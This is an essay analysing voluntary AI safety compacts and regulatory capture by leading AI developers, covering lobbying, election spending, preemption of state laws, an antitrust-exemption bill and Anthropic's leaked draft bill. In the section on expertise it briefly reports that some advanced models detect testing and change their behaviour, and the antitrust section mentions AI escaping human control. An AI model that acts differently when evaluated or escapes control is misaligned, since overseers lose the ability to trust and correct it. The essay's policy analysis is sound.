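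Negotiators can be precise about things that change slowly, such as what inspectors may see, when a report is due and who receives it. A promise to give government testers 30 days with every new model stays clear however capable the model is. But a company can follow a procedure perfectly and achieve nothing, as members of Responsible Care could, so a compact also needs a measure of results that somebody keeps up to date.

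**Expiry dates** bring the parties back to negotiate, but their effect depends heavily on what expires. The 1969 settlement with American car makers banned joint statements to regulators for ten years, so the companies only had to wait. In Britain's energy agreements, the tax discount expires, and companies have to ask for a new one. When the government replaced the scheme in 2013, it introduced the fee for missed targets. It is therefore safer to let the government's concession expire and keep the firms' duties in force until something replaces them. For example, the White House could announce that it will stop holding back regulation after a certain date unless every signatory has completed an audit. This would work only if companies believed that regulation might follow.

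**Scheduled reviews** are gentler and easy to weaken. The European car makers' interim goal for 2003 was too lenient to give much warning, and the Commission was reviewing a pledge it had negotiated itself. A better review would compare progress with a steady path toward the final target, and someone who had not negotiated the deal would publish the result.

For AI, a yearly review could miss several generations of models. A compact could instead require a review before each major release. Companies would then be tempted to call a release minor, so the compact would also need a fixed date by which a review must happen, even if no major release has triggered one.

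**Automatic conversion** goes furthest. Legislators pass a law in advance that takes effect if the voluntary approach fails. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) models a similar policy, in which farmers receive help with the cost of protecting water but face compulsory controls or taxes if the water misses a set standard. The Danish energy agreements had much the same effect because the tax already existed.

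Conversion keeps the threat of legislation from fading after a compact is signed. In the earlier example, a firm saves 49 by breaking a promise of 7 units. If breaking it automatically triggers a law that costs the firm 120, the firm loses more than it saves, whoever is in office.

The event that triggers a law has to be chosen carefully, because firms will try to prevent it, as car makers did when California's exhaust rules depended on devices being approved. If an AI law took effect when an auditor found a serious failure, companies would have a reason to hire auditors who find none. A missed deadline for publishing an audit would be a harder trigger to manipulate.

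A law that simply made each company's own promises binding would reward the companies that had promised least. Technical limits fixed in the law years ahead might be useless by the time they applied. A safer law would require independent audits, access for inspectors and incident reports, and let a regulator set the technical limits when the law took effect.

All of this requires legislators to act before anything has gone wrong, and governments often negotiate compacts to avoid having to legislate. The White House was weighing whether to turn the September accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but a divided Congress may be no more willing to pass a law that takes effect later than one that takes effect now. Officials can achieve part of the same result with existing powers. For example, a department that buys AI services can include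 a contract term that stops its payments if the supplier's audit is late.

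## Corporate capture when a few developers dominate

An official who can stop payments to an AI supplier may hesitate to do so if no other company can do the same work. Such dependence is one route to regulatory capture. In 2026 critics accused the leading AI developers of capture both when they fought regulation and when they asked for it, so assessing these accusations requires knowing what theories of capture predict and what would count as proof.

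### Four accounts of capture, and a test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often welcome regulation because a government can do for firms what they cannot do for themselves, such as keep out new competitors or hold back a rival product. In return, firms offer politicians votes and money. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways had less to fear from trucks because they carried freight over long distances.

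Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why the public rarely outlobbies an industry. A rule that costs each of 100 million households $5 may earn one company $500 million. The company will hire lobbyists, while each household has little reason to read the rule and can hope that others will object.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, focused on private information. Suppose an agency discovers that a regulated firm's costs are low. Legislators would cut the prices the firm may charge if they knew, so the firm gains if the agency keeps quiet and might later reward an official with a job. They concluded that legislators should make such secrets less valuable to the firm, even if this makes regulation somewhat less efficient.

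Officials who already share an industry's views can favor it without being rewarded. The law professor James Kwak (2013) calls this cultural capture. He argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tended to adopt the views of bankers because they identified with them, looked up to them or knew them socially. Such officials may sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

With four theories available, it is easy to explain almost any policy as capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should:

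1. say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry meant to cause this move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly done so.

An industry can get the policy it wants without having captured officials, since the policy may have been right or officials may have chosen it for their own reasons. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth keeping. The usual remedy for weak capture is to repair the rule rather than repeal it.

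### Why the number of firms matters

Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $10 billion and benefit the public by $15 billion. A $60 million lobbying campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, saving the industry an expected $1 billion. The table compares an industry of five equal firms with one of 500, each overseen by an agency with 50 inspectors.

| | 5 firms | 500 firms |
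|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule to each firm | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Average gain to each firm from the campaign | $200 million | $2 million |
| Would one firm pay for the whole campaign? | Yes | No |
| Inspectors available | Ten for each firm | One for every ten firms |

Any of the five large firms would pay for the campaign alone and still gain $140 million. At least 30 of the 500 firms would have to agree to share the cost. The campaign costs the public $1.5 billion on average, or about $4.40 for each of 340 million Americans, which is too little to make most of them write a letter in protest.

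The same concentration makes the industry easier to supervise. Ten inspectors can get to know one company well, and a minister can gather five chief executives in one room. The small number of executives makes it easier for them to agree on precautions, but also to agree to do less, as the car makers did with smog controls.

A government can replace one of 500 suppliers much more easily than one of five. If only a few companies can build the best AI models, officials may need them to explain the technology, equip the armed forces and keep investing. In 1956, the Defense Department helped AT&T keep its manufacturing arm for a similar reason.

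The example assumes that the five firms want the same thing, but large AI developers often want different things. A company that already pays for outside testing would lose little from a law requiring it, while its competitors would lose more. It may therefore support the law and point out weaknesses in its competitors' arguments, which can help officials who lack the expertise to find them.

### Expertise and jobs

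For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

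The study is useful early evidence about where to look for capture. It cannot show that capture has happened, because it collected opinions about how companies gain influence and did not trace any policy change to a company's action.

Control of information is the hardest of these channels to judge. Developers could disclose more, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure alone will not let officials evaluate the most advanced systems, because some recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour. An official with every training record might still need the developer's engineers to interpret a result. This dependence would give the company influence it had not sought, and Carpenter and Moss's test would not count that as capture unless the company exploited it.

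Staff moves between government and industry can also give companies influence, because officials who expect to look for a job in industry may avoid offending the companies that could offer one. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Ben Buchanan went from the Biden White House to advising AI companies. Neither move is evidence of favouritism in office, since people with this expertise have few other employers.

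The pay gap makes this worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that outside evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. A government tester would face the same temptation. Karpf also observes that AI safety is a very small world, and Kwak would expect cultural capture in such a setting.

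### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Because the totals include lobbying both for and against regulation, they are a better measure of how much the companies care about policy than of which policies they want.

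Election spending is easier to interpret because AI's political groups have taken sides on regulation. These groups include super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. The largest such network is Leading the Future. Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic.

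Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), used official filings to track the two networks' spending. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, lost in June.

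Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it reported having $34 million in hand.

This spending is good evidence for the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the donors clearly meant to change policy, but it is weak evidence that they succeeded. Bores might have lost anyway, and he told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The effect on other politicians is harder to see, because a state legislator who watched that race might drop an AI bill to avoid becoming the next target, and no filing would record the decision.

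The filings may also conceal who paid. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Overriding state laws

With Congress deadlocked, California, New York and other states have written most of America's binding rules on frontier AI. Several federal proposals would preempt, or override, some of them. A bipartisan draft in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It became the FRONTIER Act, a House bill led by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. A Senate draft also combined preemption with new federal powers, including the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

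There is a good case for a single national standard. When a developer releases the same model everywhere, writing slightly different reports for several states does little to make it safer, and a federal agency can afford more testers than a state can. Preempting state laws in exchange for a strong federal law could protect the public better.

Preemption in exchange for a weak law would do the opposite, and it would also weaken later compacts by removing the threat of state legislation. A three-year limit on preemption would preserve some of that threat, because companies would know that states could legislate again.

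### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Stigler's theory predicts that large firms will favour rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. A safety programme with a fixed cost of $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 25% at one with $20 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI safety rules to a hypothetical approval process for generic drugs that is written by brand-name drugmakers and costs too much for any generic to reach the market.

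Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California did. Lawfare notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that rules should spare companies that do not work at the frontier. But even a good exemption for start-ups does not help companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders and are large enough for the rules to cover but much poorer than the leaders. These companies are therefore most at risk, along with developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter.

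Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the challenger Cohere, has argued that the leading developers' calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports his criticism, along with plans by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for their own standards body. Gomez has an obvious interest in the argument, but he could still be right. If three companies write the standards, they might require tests that only a developer that controls every copy of its model can carry out, and no open-model developer could pass, even if its model were harmless.

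### The antitrust-exemption bill

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. An agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous model could break that law even if safety was their only motive. In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to protect such agreements. In his office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks presented the bill as a way to combat Chinese espionage.

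Besides espionage, the bill covers AI that could help someone build a biological weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control or improve itself in a way that risks any of these. Companies could share information about such risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing or release if they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

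Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for letting AI companies coordinate on security. Chinese developers have been copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If one American company restricts access to a powerful model while a competitor sells an equally good one to everybody, the copiers can use the competitor's. To prevent this, companies would have to restrict access together, but their lawyers fear that this would be illegal. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

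The article also cites as precedent a 2014 announcement by federal agencies that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Uncertainty remained, partly because such a statement does not stop private lawsuits, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The authors disclose that they had drafted a similar AI proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are informed but not neutral.

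The bill has real safeguards. Companies that claim the exemption must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose was anything but reducing the risk. A court can stop an agreement if the Attorney General shows that it is likely to increase the danger overall. The bill's text also has four weaknesses:

- Notice is not permission. Companies could start a joint delay as soon as they had sent the letter.
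- The notice stays secret. A customer or small competitor with good grounds to sue might never learn that the agreement exists.
- An explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the part on sharing information, not to the part on joint delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should still rule out a delay meant to protect profits, but a court would have to work out the companies' motives.
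- The exemption has no expiry date.

The settlement over the car makers' smog agreement let them share basic research but banned them from agreeing to delay. This bill would let AI developers do both. The comparison is only partly fair, because the car makers held back a device that made their product safer, while AI developers would hold back a product that might be dangerous. But a joint delay could also protect the companies' existing models from competition with a better and safer one.

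*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) asked antitrust experts whether developers needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, only Congress can let them do so, which also supports the case for the bill.

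The future of the AI antitrust exemption is uncertain. Senators had tried to add a narrow version to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broader one as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

A compromise could protect information-sharing immediately but require the Justice Department to approve any joint delay, perhaps within a week. The department could disclose that the agreement exists and how long it lasts while keeping the technical details secret. Each delay would end after a few months unless the department renewed it.

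### Do the developers want regulation or protection?

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

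*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei argues that commercial pressure makes it dangerous for any developer to race and costly for any one to stop alone. A leading company can set an example that others copy, and he says Anthropic has several times given up revenue to do so. It began admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

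Amodei's critics also disagree with each other. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He thinks evaluators, like bank supervisors, need the backing of a government that can impose heavy fines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

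Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argues that companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves, a view close to Stigler's. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, opposes any AI regulator. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicts long approval queues for models while China carries on without the same constraints.

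The best evidence so far comes from a bill that Anthropic drafted and privately showed to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October. In June Amodei had called for compulsory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, and for a federal power to block models that failed. The draft would have made that power hard to use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises its main terms:

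- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

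Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, although the technology was changing fast. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates its own research.

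Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put the company's published ideas into legal language and left out some provisions the company would eventually like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise part of the draft.

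The draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress has not enacted it and so policy has not changed. It could be evidence of attempted capture. The table suggests other evidence that would help distinguish a company that wants protection from one that wants effective rules.

| Evidence | Suggests protection | Suggests effective rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private drafts | Weaker than the company's public proposals | As strict as its public proposals |
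| A stricter bill from someone else | The company lobbies against it | The company supports it, even at a cost |
| Evaluators | The company chooses and pays them | The company accepts evaluators it cannot choose |
| State laws | The company wants them gone before federal rules work | The company accepts them until then |
| Smaller rivals | They face the same fixed costs | They face duties that match the danger of their models |

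The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It has supported state safety laws, including two in California, and paid a group that campaigns for safeguards, which does not look like ordinary opposition to regulation. But its private draft was easier on developers than a bill already before Congress and would have overridden one of the California laws Anthropic had backed. The company's lobbying on the FRONTIER Act will be better evidence than another essay.

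A company can sincerely fear its technology and still prefer rules that suit its business. To judge a proposal without having to settle the company's motives, legislators can ask whether they would want the same rule if a rival, or nobody in the industry, had suggested it.

### When the government has the leverage

The draft's limits on federal power may also have come from Anthropic's own experience of that power. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

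Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in place while it considered the case.

The department had a serious argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces may lawfully act, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker might forbid its use in a crisis. That argument would justify ending the contract and buying from another company, but not penalizing Anthropic's sales to everyone else. Such a penalty could lead other developers to give up a safety restriction whenever an official objects.

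In the summer, the government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models for 18 days. Just Security attributes this to concern about what the models could do, and the concern may well have been justified. But Politico reported that officials made the decision in a rush of phone calls with the company's executives, so outsiders could not easily check the reasons.

These episodes complicate the usual advice that governments should threaten companies more credibly. The power to block a model strengthens a safety compact, but an official could also use that power to demand political loyalty, favourable chatbot answers or help with surveillance. A company with few rivals is a convenient target because pressuring it can affect millions of users.

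Anthropic's draft dealt with this danger by making the government go to court first, which would be too slow if someone were already using a model to attack a hospital. A law could instead let one named agency suspend a model for two weeks on published grounds, with a judge's approval needed for anything longer. The judge would weigh the harm from acting against the harm from waiting.

### Remedies

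Hiring its own technical staff would make the government less dependent on developers for information. At $400,000 each, 100 specialists would cost $40 million a year, slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, matched private salaries to recruit specialists. Better pay would not protect the staff from political pressure, so they would also need the right to publish their findings and a director whom the White House could not easily dismiss.

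**Tripartism**, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), gives public-interest groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue. If officials and the company agreed on a lenient deal, the group could object before they signed it or sue afterwards.

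A company could capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a rival could accuse a timid group of selling out and replace it. This could be difficult in AI, where many safety organisations share donors, friends and former colleagues with the developers. A government could widen the choice by inviting unions, consumer groups and smaller AI companies. Members who saw security-sensitive tests would need clearance, and a group that opposed every compromise could make negotiations pointless. A government could still give outsiders a seat when it discusses auditing rules or deadlines, which involve few secrets.

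**Contact disclosure** would require officials to publish their meetings with companies and any legal text that companies send them. Anthropic agreed to revise its draft within days of Politico's report, which suggests that disclosure can work quickly. Officials may hear fewer frank warnings if everything becomes public, so the rule should exempt reports of security flaws and incidents, but not proposed wording for a law.

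**Cooling-off periods** make officials who leave government wait before working for companies they have regulated. A year may be enough in AI, because inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. But a broad ban could discourage specialists from joining the government, particularly if they would earn a fifth of what a developer pays. A narrower rule could bar them only from companies whose models they had tested, and they could be paid while they wait. People who move from a developer to an agency should sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer.

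Cooling-off periods do little about Kwak's cultural capture, because an official can admire a company without wanting to work there. Agencies could counter this by recruiting from several fields. An aviation inspector or a hospital safety engineer may know less about language models than a former AI researcher, but would be less likely to accept a missing safeguard as normal just because every developer lacks it.
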